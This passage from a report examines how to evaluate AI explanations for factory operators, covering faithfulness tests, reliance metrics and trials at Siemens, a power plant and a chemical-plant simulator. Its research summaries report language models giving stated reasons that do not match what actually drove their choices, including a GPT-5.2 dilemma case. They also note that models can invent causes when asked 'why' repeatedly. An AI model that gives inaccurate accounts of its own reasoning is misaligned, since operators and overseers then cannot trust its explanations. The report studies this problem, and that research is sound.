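A text can pass all six rules while containing very little information. The typical output of Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was that the measured quantity had changed, indicating a problem with the process. Only 14 per cent of its accepted texts quoted a measurement from the evidence, compared with 15 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, 45 per cent for Mistral 7B and 65 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B. But Qwen2.5 32B took about 15 seconds per text, while Llama 3.2 took a quarter of a second. The fallback template always includes two lines of evidence, so an operator would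 often learn more from it than from an accepted text by Llama 3.2.

In *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) found the same trade-off with sensor data on people walking, sitting or lying down. When the prompt described the sensors, Llama 3 70B wrote richer explanations, but it sometimes mistook the importance scores for the movements themselves and made up what the person had been doing. Adding the instruction "Do NOT infer sensor magnitudes or human motions" stopped this. On the filling line, the same instruction would rule out the remark that the filler had room to run faster, which might be the part an operator finds most useful.

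Readers seem to prefer richer text even when plainer text would serve them better. In Pourghasem's survey of twelve people, the nine non-experts rated Llama 3 70B's explanations as more faithful than those from a template, although the template copied the scores exactly. The three experts' faithfulness ratings showed no clear difference between the two.

A process engineer could recover some of the lost detail by writing the mechanisms in advance. For each feature, the engineer might approve one sentence for a positive score and one for a negative score, such as "heavy canisters leave a margin before the weight checker stops the line". The narrator could then use only these sentences. The approved checks in Klymenko's system work similarly.

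### When one model both recommends and explains

All of these checks compare the narrator's text with a table of scores that the narrator did not produce. No such table exists when a single language model reads the line data, recommends "increase" and gives its own reasons. KernelSHAP could produce one, but only by running the language model on many altered cases. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out two further difficulties: a language model can give different answers to the same input, and asking it for an explanation may change its decision.

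Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test such reasons by asking whether they help to predict what the model will do next. In February 2026 they gave 18 language models descriptions of people, such as patients who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

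gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have access to some information about their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

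But some explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. This happened in 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, 7.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 15.1 per cent for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would not take active measures, but it did swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

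Researchers can also train a model so that they know what drives its choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the attributes of a choice, then prompted the models for those weights. The correlation between the weights they gave and the actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the attribute that a model's answer gives as decisive with the one that best accounts for its choices. Where the two differed, removing or neutralising the second more often had the larger effect.

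A factory would also have to consider whether the language model gives good advice. Klymenko gave the four local models the detectors' evidence without the verdict and asked them for the cause. The detectors were right in 90 per cent of incidents, Qwen2.5 7B in 59 per cent, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.2 in about 52 per cent, and Mistral 7B in 47 per cent. The four models are small by late 2026 standards, and a leading model might do much better.

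Looking inside a model may eventually show whether its stated reasons are accurate. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters and then asked them about the preferences they had learned. In the models that answered accurately, the choice and the report relied on more similar parts of the network than in the others. The method requires access to the network's internals, which a factory doesn't have if it rents a commercial model over the internet. Such a factory can still test a stated reason by changing the input, as with the forest, but it must run each test several times because the model's answers can vary.

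## How can one test whether an explanation helps?

Even if the feature scores describe the forest accurately and the sentence on the phone reports them correctly, an operator who reads it may decide no better than one who gets only the advice. Comparing the text with the model can't show whether the explanation helps, because that comparison doesn't involve the operator.

### Tests with and without people

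*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

A functionally grounded evaluation uses a program instead of human participants. The program measures a property that researchers accept as a stand-in for quality, such as the explanation's word count, or the share of stated reasons that change the forest's output when the software resets them. This costs little and suits methods that are not ready to be tested on people. But Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for kinds of explanation that have already been validated in experiments with people, and Kernan Freire and colleagues report no such experiment for their sentence about line speed.

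In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the task. Students could read invented line data on a website, with or without the explanation, and choose a speed. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them and control details such as time pressure. But students who have never seen a filler foam over lack the knowledge an operator would use to reject bad advice.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task, or part of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such trials to include explanations written by people as a baseline. On the detergent line, the baseline could be a note from an experienced colleague. If "this product foams above the current speed" helped operators more than the explanation citing the 123 grams, the factory would know what kind of sentence to aim for.

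Most experiments use only the simplified task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. The participants were novices in 20 of them, and 7 used a simulated AI.

### Asking operators what they think

Opinions are the easiest thing to measure. Operators can rate how satisfied they are with the explanation, how useful they find it, and how much they trust the phone. Kernan Freire and colleagues collected similar evidence in their interviews at the detergent factory. Interviews can reveal that nobody knows what "TAKT" means, or that the text is too long to read beside a running machine. Satisfaction also matters because operators who dislike the app may stop opening it, but their opinions are a poor guide to their decisions.

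In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. Half of them also saw the words that had influenced the classifier highlighted. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. But people who saw the highlighting corrected their own mistakes more often when the classifier's advice was right, a difference that a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

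People's statements about their own reliance are only a little better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it, so the statements account for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Studies of industrial tasks also use such statements. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard, measures reliance as participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions.

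Perceived understanding has the same weakness. After reading that the canister is heavy, an operator can honestly tick "I understand why the phone recommends this" without knowing whether a heavier canister would strengthen the advice.

### Predicting what the phone will recommend

Researchers can test understanding by having operators predict the classifier's output, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. The operator sees line data and an explanation, and the right answer is whatever the classifier outputs, even if it is bad advice. The recommendation at the start of the factory's sentence would have to be removed first, because it gives away the answer. Alternatively, operators could study the sentences for twenty past cases and then predict the output for new ones. In a related test, operators say what would have to change for the phone to recommend something else.

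Being able to predict the phone's advice has some practical value. An operator who has learned that it recommends more speed whenever canisters are heavy and the line is slow, whether or not the batch is foaming, knows when to be careful. But the same operator might still fail to notice that today's batch is foaming, and so follow bad advice that they could have predicted.

### A hundred recommendations

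Adherence is easy to record but can be misleading. In an invented example, 80 of 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. A decision is correct if the operator follows right advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| Adherence | 68 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 74 |

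Adherence rises by 22 points, which would look splendid in a project report, while the number of correct decisions rises by 2. Even this small gain disappears if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose that following wrong advice costs three times as much as missing right advice, as in the earlier example where a failed speed increase lost 600 canisters and a successful one gained 200. In units of one missed opportunity, the costs are:

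without the text: 20 × 1 + 8 × 3 = 44

with the text: 8 × 1 + 18 × 3 = 62

The text makes matters worse as soon as following wrong advice costs more than 1.2 times as much as missing right advice.

Without the text, the operator followed 75 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice, and so could tell them apart to some extent. With the text, the operator followed 90 per cent of both. The operator no longer distinguished good advice from bad, and made slightly more correct decisions only because most of the advice was good. An operator who followed all 100 recommendations without reading anything would make 80 correct decisions at a cost of 60, which is better on both measures than the operator with the text.

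A much milder version of this happened in a real experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on adherence did not differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

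*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) turns this distinction into a calculation. It compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task, and divides the shortfall into two losses. One comes from following advice too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to tell cases apart. A factory could reduce the first loss with a simple instruction such as "follow the phone unless you see foam", but reducing the second requires better information.

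### What the operator would have done anyway

Counting correct decisions has another gap. When an operator follows right advice, the phone may have changed the operator's mind or merely confirmed a plan. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and they count only the cases in which the advice contradicts the initial decision. From these they calculate two ratios:

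relative AI reliance = initial errors corrected after right advice / all initial errors followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right decisions kept against wrong advice / all right decisions followed by wrong advice

To apply them to the hundred recommendations, suppose the operator only chooses between speeding up and leaving the speed alone. The operator's own plan matches the phone's advice in 50 of the 80 cases where the advice is right and in 5 of the 20 where it is wrong, and the operator keeps every plan that matches. In the remaining cases, the advice could correct 30 initial errors and spoil 15 right plans.

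| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 10 of 30 (33%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 15 (80%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

So the text made the operator much more willing to accept a correction, and almost unable to defend a right decision against bad advice.

In the hotel-review experiment, the highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, which was at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply follow more advice, right or wrong. Reporting only one of these ratios could hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features, but they lowered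 relative self-reliance.

Neither ratio counts the five cases in which the phone confirmed the operator's own mistake, though the resulting foam makes just as much mess. Initial decisions are also awkward to collect at a running machine, because operators would have to enter a plan before each recommendation, and this may itself change what they do. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. Twenty of their 22 studies used the two-step procedure, so the results may be better than those of a phone that only sends advice. On the line, the speed setting when the advice arrives might serve as a rough record of the operator's plan.

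### Measuring production

The factory ultimately wants more good canisters per shift, with fewer stops and less waste. Production figures include every consequence of a decision, even those the researchers did not foresee, but they also depend on the product, the raw material, breakdowns and the crew. On a line that switches between more than a hundred detergents, an explanation on a phone would need a very large effect to be noticeable among these other influences. If output rose after the factory introduced the assistant, nobody could tell from the figures whether the advice, the explanation or an easier mix of orders was responsible.

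### A trial on the detergent line

A sound trial would keep the recommendations the same and vary only the text beside them. Some operators would get "Increase speed" on its own, and others would also get the real explanation about the canister weight and the record speed. A third group would get a placebo explanation, which reads like a real one but gives no information about the case, such as "I recommend increasing speed, as the current line data support a higher setting."

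The placebo is needed because any reason, even an empty one, may persuade people. If operators responded the same way to the placebo and the real sentence, the 123 grams and the 15 TAKT would have no effect on their response. Experimenters outside industry have used placebo texts for the same purpose. The placebo should be about as long as the real sentence and appear at the same moment, so that the two groups spend similar time reading.

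The trial must also include some advice that the researchers know is wrong. The safest source is the factory's own records. Engineers pick out past situations with a known outcome, such as a speed increase that led to foaming, and operators work through them on a tablet away from the line. Their mistakes can't cause an overflow there, but they also can't see or hear the machine, so the researchers should at least add a photograph of the filler.

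On the live line, engineers could insert a few wrong but harmless recommendations, for example to run slightly slower for no reason. Each would reduce output by a few canisters. The control system would still enforce a speed limit, and a supervisor with a list of the false recommendations could cancel any of them. Operators should agree beforehand to a trial in which some advice is deliberately wrong. Knowing this would probably make them more watchful than usual, but it would affect all three groups. Harmless errors can't show how operators react to expensive ones, so the replayed cases would still be necessary.

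A factory trial should also keep the proportion of wrong advice near the classifier's real error rate. Schemmer and colleagues made half of their advice wrong, which is efficient for calculating the ratios, but factory operators would soon ignore the phone if every second recommendation were wrong. Engineers would have to judge afterwards which ordinary live recommendations were right, without knowing what text the operator saw or what the operator did. Everyone should agree on the costs of the two kinds of mistake before the trial begins, because a vendor who could choose them afterwards could make the text look successful. With the invented figures above, the text is a small success at equal costs and a clear failure at three to one.

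### Few operators, and they talk

If the phone randomly showed or omitted the reason for each recommendation, an operator who read about heavy canisters at ten o'clock would still remember it at eleven, when the reason was missing. Randomly assigning whole shifts or whole lines reduces this carryover. Assigning lines separates the groups more than assigning shifts does, but every line has its own machines and products, and with only two or three lines these differences could hide the effect of the text.

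Some rough numbers show what a trial by shift would take. Suppose operators follow 40 per cent of wrong recommendations without the text, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60 per cent. By the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), they need about 95 wrong recommendations per version if all decisions are independent. Decisions within a shift are not independent, because the same two people make them. The standard correction multiplies the number by

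1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong recommendations in a shift and ρ measures how alike the decisions within a shift are, from 0 to 1. With 20 recommendations per shift, 4 of them wrong, and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.3. Each version then needs about 124 wrong recommendations, or 31 shifts, and all three versions together need 93 shifts. On a line that runs around the clock, that is a month.

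A month-long test would include few people, because three shifts of two operators make only six a day, and many of them return the next day. Adding shifts would make the result more precise for these operators but tell the researchers little about operators elsewhere. One veteran who always ignores the phone could noticeably change the result.

Operators also talk to each other at the handover, so the night shift may hear that the phone's message about the heavy canisters was right and act on this in a shift without the text. This makes the groups more alike, so the trial underestimates the effect of the text, whether good or bad. If each crew works with all three versions in random order, differences between crews matter less, but a crew can't unlearn what it has already read. Running the trial at several plants would help most. Researchers have run a trial with industrial workers at Siemens,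 so such trials are at least possible.

### Language models as judges

All this is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations produced by SHAP, LIME and three other methods. It rated eight qualities from 1 to 7 in four roles, ranging from a machine-learning developer to an end user without technical knowledge. The average rating was highest for clarity (5.70) and lowest for actionability (2.89), which is how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step.

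The study, from September 2026, reports a correlation of 0.693 between these ratings and those of 48 people recruited online. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The people rated explanations of two models' predictions of whether one telecoms customer would cancel, and the correlation is calculated from 32 pairs of averages, one for each of eight qualities of four text explanations. If people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, that alone produces a positive correlation, even if they disagree about which explanation is best.

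People and GPT-5.4 agreed on some qualities much more than others. They ranked the four explanations identically for simplicity, but the correlation was 0.200 for trust calibration (how well an explanation helps someone trust the classifier neither too much nor too little) and −0.894 for actionability. The explanations that people found most helpful for acting tended to get GPT-5.4's lowest actionability ratings. With only four explanations, any of these figures could change a lot in a larger study. But actionability and trust calibration matter most to an operator, and so far there is no good reason to trust GPT-5.4's ratings of either.

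The faithfulness ratings are doubtful too. They barely correlated (−0.127) with the results of a test in which the researchers removed the features an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the model's output changed. They correlated strongly (0.749) with how stable the feature rankings were under small changes to the input. However, GPT-5.4's prompt included the name of the explanation method, so the ratings may partly reflect the reputation of SHAP, which was also more stable than LIME.

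Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend the judge for screening large numbers of explanations, not as a replacement for people. A factory could use it to drop the most confusing of ten draft sentences before showing the others to operators.

### Counting "why" questions

COALA, the EU project behind the detergent assistant, planned an "X-WHY" test for the explanations of digital assistants, according to the project profile *COALA* from EFFRA, a European association for manufacturing research. Testers find out how many "why" questions in a row a user expects to ask in a given situation, then count how many in a row the assistant can answer.

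An operator on the detergent line might ask why the phone recommends running the line faster, and learn that the canister is 123 grams over the limit. The operator might then ask why that matters, and why a faster line would make canisters lighter. COALA's WHY engine, which AI4Europe describes as a prototype, could probably answer only the first of these three questions, because its inputs cover the model and the case but not how a filling machine works.

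The idea has some merit, because the other measures don't show whether an explanation goes as deep as its reader wants. But the test counts false answers as well as true ones. A current language model can keep answering "why" for as long as someone asks, inventing causes where it has none, and would get a perfect score. The test also doesn't involve a decision, so a perfect score would be consistent with every number in the table of a hundred recommendations.

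COALA does not seem to have published a score. The project documents listed in CORDIS's *COgnitive Assisted agile manufacturing for a LAbor force* include a report on the theory of the WHY engine and a prototype for demonstration at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, but no report devoted to the test. According to BIBA's press release, people at an Italian textile academy did their tasks 42 per cent better with COALA than in a scenario without it. This figure compares having the whole assistant with having none of it, so it doesn't measure what the explanations contributed.

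### Learning from deployment

Some practitioners doubt that formal studies are worth the effort. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, argue that useful feedback comes only from people working on the real problem. They had previously built a system for screening child-welfare cases and found that user studies took up people's time, often outside working hours, and left out much of what makes real decisions complicated.

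Their wind-turbine system uses about 1,400 features to predict whether a brake pad is about to fail. Analysts pass its warnings, along with SHAP scores and similar past cases, to an operations team, which decides whether to send technicians up the turbine. Sending them is expensive and can be dangerous. The researchers planned to introduce the system, collect the company's usual performance figures for one to three months, and compare them with figures from similar periods in the past. They had not started this evaluation when they wrote the paper.

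They discuss three possible measures. Total downtime is closest to what the company cares about, but it depends on too many other things. The number of brake-pad failures compared with the number of inspections is more specific, but only about one pad fails per month across all the turbines. They prefer the share of warnings that somebody investigates, because it is practical to track and, in their view, captures the quality of decisions. This is hard to accept, because that share only measures adherence to the warnings and would rise just as much if the explanations persuaded the team to send technicians up healthy turbines.

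Zytek and colleagues are surely right that deployment reveals problems that nobody would think to include in a study. The detergent team, for instance, learned by visiting the factory that operators cared more about solving problems than about tuning machines. But a company can run a controlled comparison while deploying a system. The wind company could send out all the warnings as planned and leave out the explanations for a randomly chosen half of its wind farms. Technicians' findings would show which of the investigated warnings were right. To check the ignored warnings, the company would also have to send technicians up a random sample of the turbines concerned.

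## What happened when industrial workers were given explanations?

Researchers have run very few controlled trials of explanations with industrial workers. The best one took place in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, but its explanations were pictures rather than text. The industrial studies with written explanations either collected opinions or compared people who got both advice and reasons with people who got neither.

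### Inspecting circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked factory workers to find defects in photographs of circuit boards. (Three of the researchers had also worked on the study of the chip factory in Lenzburg.) Each worker had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image, to approve or reject 200 boards shown in random order. Of these, 172 were faultless and 28 had a missing, wrong or faulty component.

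Beside each image, every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and a trained model's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The scores were the same for everyone, so the trial isolates the effect of the heatmap.

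All 56 workers available on one shift took part. Six ran out of time and two approved every board, so the main analysis covers 48 workers, who averaged 13.8 years of experience. The results also held with the other eight included.

The main measure was balanced accuracy:

½ × (faultless boards approved / all faultless boards + defective boards rejected / all defective boards)

Someone who approved all 200 boards would be right 86 per cent of the time but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. The table gives the average results in per cent:

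| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Defective boards found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Right advice followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | – |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | – |

The heatmaps helped workers rely on the model more appropriately. Workers who had heatmaps were no slower, at 4.88 seconds per board against 5.01 for those who saw only the model's score. About 73 per cent of the workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone. Those who saw only the score would have done better, on average, if they had always followed it.

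### Only five wrong scores

The results for the model alone imply that it misjudged five boards, missing 2 of the 28 defective ones and flagging 3 of the 172 faultless ones. The published percentages are consistent with 22 workers without heatmaps overruling 95 of 110 wrong scores in total, and 26 workers with heatmaps overruling 126 of 130.

The same percentages show how many mistakes an average worker made over the 200 images:

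| Mistakes per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled a right score | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Followed a wrong score | 0.7 | 0.2 |

About 95 per cent of the improvement came from workers who no longer overruled the model when it was right. That is a large benefit for a factory with a very accurate model, but it has less bearing on whether explanations protect people from bad advice.

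The result on bad advice is statistically significant, but the test only accounts for chance differences between workers, who all saw the same five wrong scores. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of wrong predictions, and a worker can easily dismiss a highlighted speck of dust. A less obvious mistake might have fooled more people. Such mistakes would matter much more than they did at Siemens if advice about line speed were wrong in one case out of five, as in the previous section's invented example.

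### Radiologists with heatmaps

Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel trial online in early 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each had 35 minutes to decide which of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, a patch of abnormal tissue. Seven of the X-rays did. Everyone saw the model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced it most.

The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 83.8 per cent with the heatmap and 79.1 per cent without it. Those with heatmaps followed 82.1 per cent of the right advice, compared with 72.4 per cent for those without. But they overruled 50.8 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without.

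The heatmaps therefore seem to have made the radiologists more willing to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. This still improved their results, because the model was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. With heatmaps, each radiologist overruled right advice about 4.4 fewer times and followed wrong advice about 0.3 more times. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the drop in overruling wrong scores, and it could easily be chance, because there were again only five such scores. But they had predicted a rise, and there is no sign of one. Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, 90.4 per cent, and the gain came from fewer false alarms.

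Heatmaps helped the Siemens workers reject wrong advice but didn't help the radiologists do so, possibly because the Siemens workers could check the highlighted area against a picture of a faultless board. If the part was there and looked the same, the score was wrong. An X-ray comes with no such reference, and even a specialist can find a highlighted shadow hard to interpret. The two trials differ in many other ways, though, including the people, the models and the difficulty of the task.

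### Why a heatmap may not stand for a sentence

Senoner and colleagues expected experts to judge whether the model was right by comparing the heatmap with their own knowledge. They repeated the circuit-board task with non-experts recruited through Amazon's MTurk website. The heatmap raised the non-experts' balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0.

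If people without the workers' experience benefited almost as much, expert knowledge can't explain most of the effect. A simpler explanation is that the heatmap showed people where to look. Given only a score of 60, a worker knows that something may be wrong somewhere on a board full of components and has about ten seconds to find it. With a heatmap, the worker only has to check one small area. The trial had no placebo group with randomly placed highlights, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the location.

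At Siemens, workers can check the explanation by looking for a defect in the highlighted area, and that answers the question they have to decide. Operators on the detergent line can also check an explanation, such as that a canister is 123 grams over the threshold, but after confirming the weight on the scales they may still not know whether the filler can run faster today.

The heatmap also gives workers a clue when the model is wrong. If dust lowers the score, the heatmap highlights the dust, and the worker can see that it is harmless. The detergent factory's sentence gives no such clue when the batch foams.

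The difference involves more than whether the explanation is a picture or text. "Possible missing part in the lower left corner" would direct an inspector to the same place as a heatmap, and might work almost as well. On the filling line, "this product has foamed at higher speeds, so check the filler first" would give the operator something to look at that is directly relevant to the decision. A bar chart of SHAP scores for weight and speed, though a picture, would have the same weakness as the factory's sentence.

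Using a textual explanation would also take longer than the Siemens workers spent on each board, which was about five seconds, including looking at the heatmap. An operator would have to read a sentence, find the relevant number on another screen and think about what it implies. Operators on a filling line can spare the time more easily than inspectors can, but they also have a machine to run in the meantime.

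### Power-plant operators rate a dashboard

In September 2023, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed a dashboard to operators from the coal-fired power plant in Boxberg, Germany (*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*). The dashboard reports anomalies, or unusual situations, and the operators must decide whether each one is a real problem and, if so, what to do.

The model behind it is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce the sensor readings of a plant running normally. When something unusual happens, the network reproduces the readings badly, and the size of its errors is the anomaly score. To find out which signals contributed, the software adds up each sensor's errors over the period in question. If the errors added up to 60 for the pressure in a coal mill, 30 for its temperature and 10 for its airflow, a ring-shaped chart would show contributions of 60,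 30 and 10 per cent.

These contributions are a kind of feature score, but operators can usually learn more about the plant from them than from SHAP scores, because each one measures how far a sensor's reading was from the model's estimate. They don't necessarily identify the cause, because a disturbance in one place can affect readings elsewhere, and a fault can also make the network reproduce other signals badly.

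The dashboard also explained anomalies in several other ways. It marked similar past anomalies, whose cause might be known, such as a clogged mill. A graph compared a signal's actual course with its expected one, and a list showed the alarms that had gone off at the same time.

The researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators during a training day, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked there for decades. They rated each element from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All five gave the chart of signal contributions the top rating, which placed it first among the explanations. The operators said it would help them decide where to send a field operator, the colleague who goes out into the plant to make inspections and repairs.

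Operators also liked the graph of actual and expected readings, because they otherwise had to look up a sensor's limits in another part of the control system. They found the list of alarms useful too, because searching for the relevant ones by hand takes time. Dix and colleagues had doubted that the list would add anything, since the control room already displays every alarm. With both the graph and the list, the operators seem to have valued quick access to facts about the plant more than insight into the model.

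None of these ratings concern written explanations. Some of the operators suggested a short summary in words, and Dix and colleagues added one after the workshop. It uses a template with rules for the wording, such as calling an anomaly score "very high" if it is above the 75th percentile. They also added a tool that decodes sensor names, since a young field operator may not recognise a piece of equipment from its code. They report no later test of either addition, and the prototype ran only on exported data, so nobody had used it to run the plant.

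The ratings deserve some caution because the interviewers had developed the dashboard, and some of them worked for the plant's owner. Five operators who had just seen a presentation would probably be polite about it. The operators also never had to judge during the interviews whether an alert was true or false, although Dix and colleagues designed the explanations to help them do this.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026), participants welcomed explanations of a system's advice, and four said the explanations made them more willing to act on it. But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions.

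Eye tracking also showed that when explanations were on the screen, participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less time looking at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The study interprets this as a sign that the text reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. If an operator on the detergent line did the same, reading about canister weight would take time away from watching the filler.

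*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, describes the feature scores produced by SHAP, LIME and similar methods as "rarely actionable" on the factory floor. Its example is a system that estimates workers' fatigue and uses SHAP to identify chest movement and maximum heart rate as the most important signs. A dashboard shows a fatigue score, but not whether the worker should take a break or move to another workstation. The Boxberg operators are a partial exception, because they already had someone to send and only needed to know where to send them.

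### Advice in a simulated chemical plant

The largest industrial experiment with written advice used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 participants equally into four groups. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff members, and their average age was 25. After an hour of training, they dealt with three emergencies of increasing difficulty:

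- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, so the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails, so the operator has to switch to a slow backup and adjust a pump in the meantime.
- A temperature control fails, many alarms go off, and the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague can repair the fault.

The baseline group had paper instructions and an unsorted list of alarms. A second group had the alarms sorted by importance, a third also had the instructions on screen, and a fourth also had advice from an AI system. Comparing the last two groups shows what the AI advice added.

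Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe how the system produces its advice. An influence diagram, a network of probabilities based on the plant's physical equations and on expert knowledge, estimates what is wrong and what could happen next. For each possible action a, it calculates the expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε)

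Here h is a possible state of affairs, ε is the evidence from the sensors, P is the probability of h given that evidence, and U is a number for how good or bad the result would be. The system recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose that leaving a valve alone carries a 20 per cent risk of a shutdown that costs 100 units, and that opening it costs 5 units but lowers the risk to 2 per cent. Leaving the valve alone has an expected utility of −20 and opening it has one of −7, so the system recommends opening it.

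The influence diagram can only recommend a range of settings. A separate program, which learned by trial and error in the simulator, suggests an exact value. Participants saw that value if it fell within the recommended range, and otherwise they saw the range.

The advice appeared in an on-screen box that named the cause of the problem, often before any alarm went off, and listed the steps to take. According to Amazu and colleagues, it also described the fault's possible consequences. The advice therefore included an explanation, but one that was about the plant and did not mention the model's features. It answered two of an operator's five questions: what would change and what could go wrong.

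### Faster recoveries, but less awareness

The AI advice helped with the two easier emergencies:

| Emergency | Group with AI advice, compared with on-screen instructions only |
|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, no difference in consequences |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, a significant difference in consequences |
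| Temperature control fails, many alarms | No significant difference except in the number of alarms acknowledged |

Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" in the first two emergencies, but this adds little because, for those two, they defined it by recovery time. The fastest quarter of participants counted as "optimal" and the slower half as "poor". The consequences, such as a safe tank or a shutdown, matter more, and they differed significantly in only one of the three emergencies.

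The researchers made more than thirty statistical comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably come out significant by chance alone. The difference in acknowledged alarms could be one of them, but the faster recoveries are much too clear to be due to chance. Still, the advice made the least difference in the hardest emergency, when operators presumably needed it most.

Abbas and colleagues compared the same two kinds of support, using questionnaires, eye tracking and questions asked while participants worked. People with AI advice reported a lower workload. They also had lower situational awareness, meaning they understood less well what was happening in the plant and what would happen next. In the abstract, the researchers write that the system increased situational awareness, but in the results section they report a decrease and warn of over-reliance. The eye tracking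 fits the decrease, because participants with AI advice looked mostly at the advice and the controls during critical alarms.

People who were shown the cause of the fault in the box still knew less about the state of the plant than people who had to work through the instructions themselves. This suggests that giving operators reasons may not keep them alert. An operator who fixes a problem quickly may not need to know much more about it. The lost knowledge would matter if the advice were wrong, but the researchers treated the advice as close to ideal in these scenarios and did not insert wrong recommendations.

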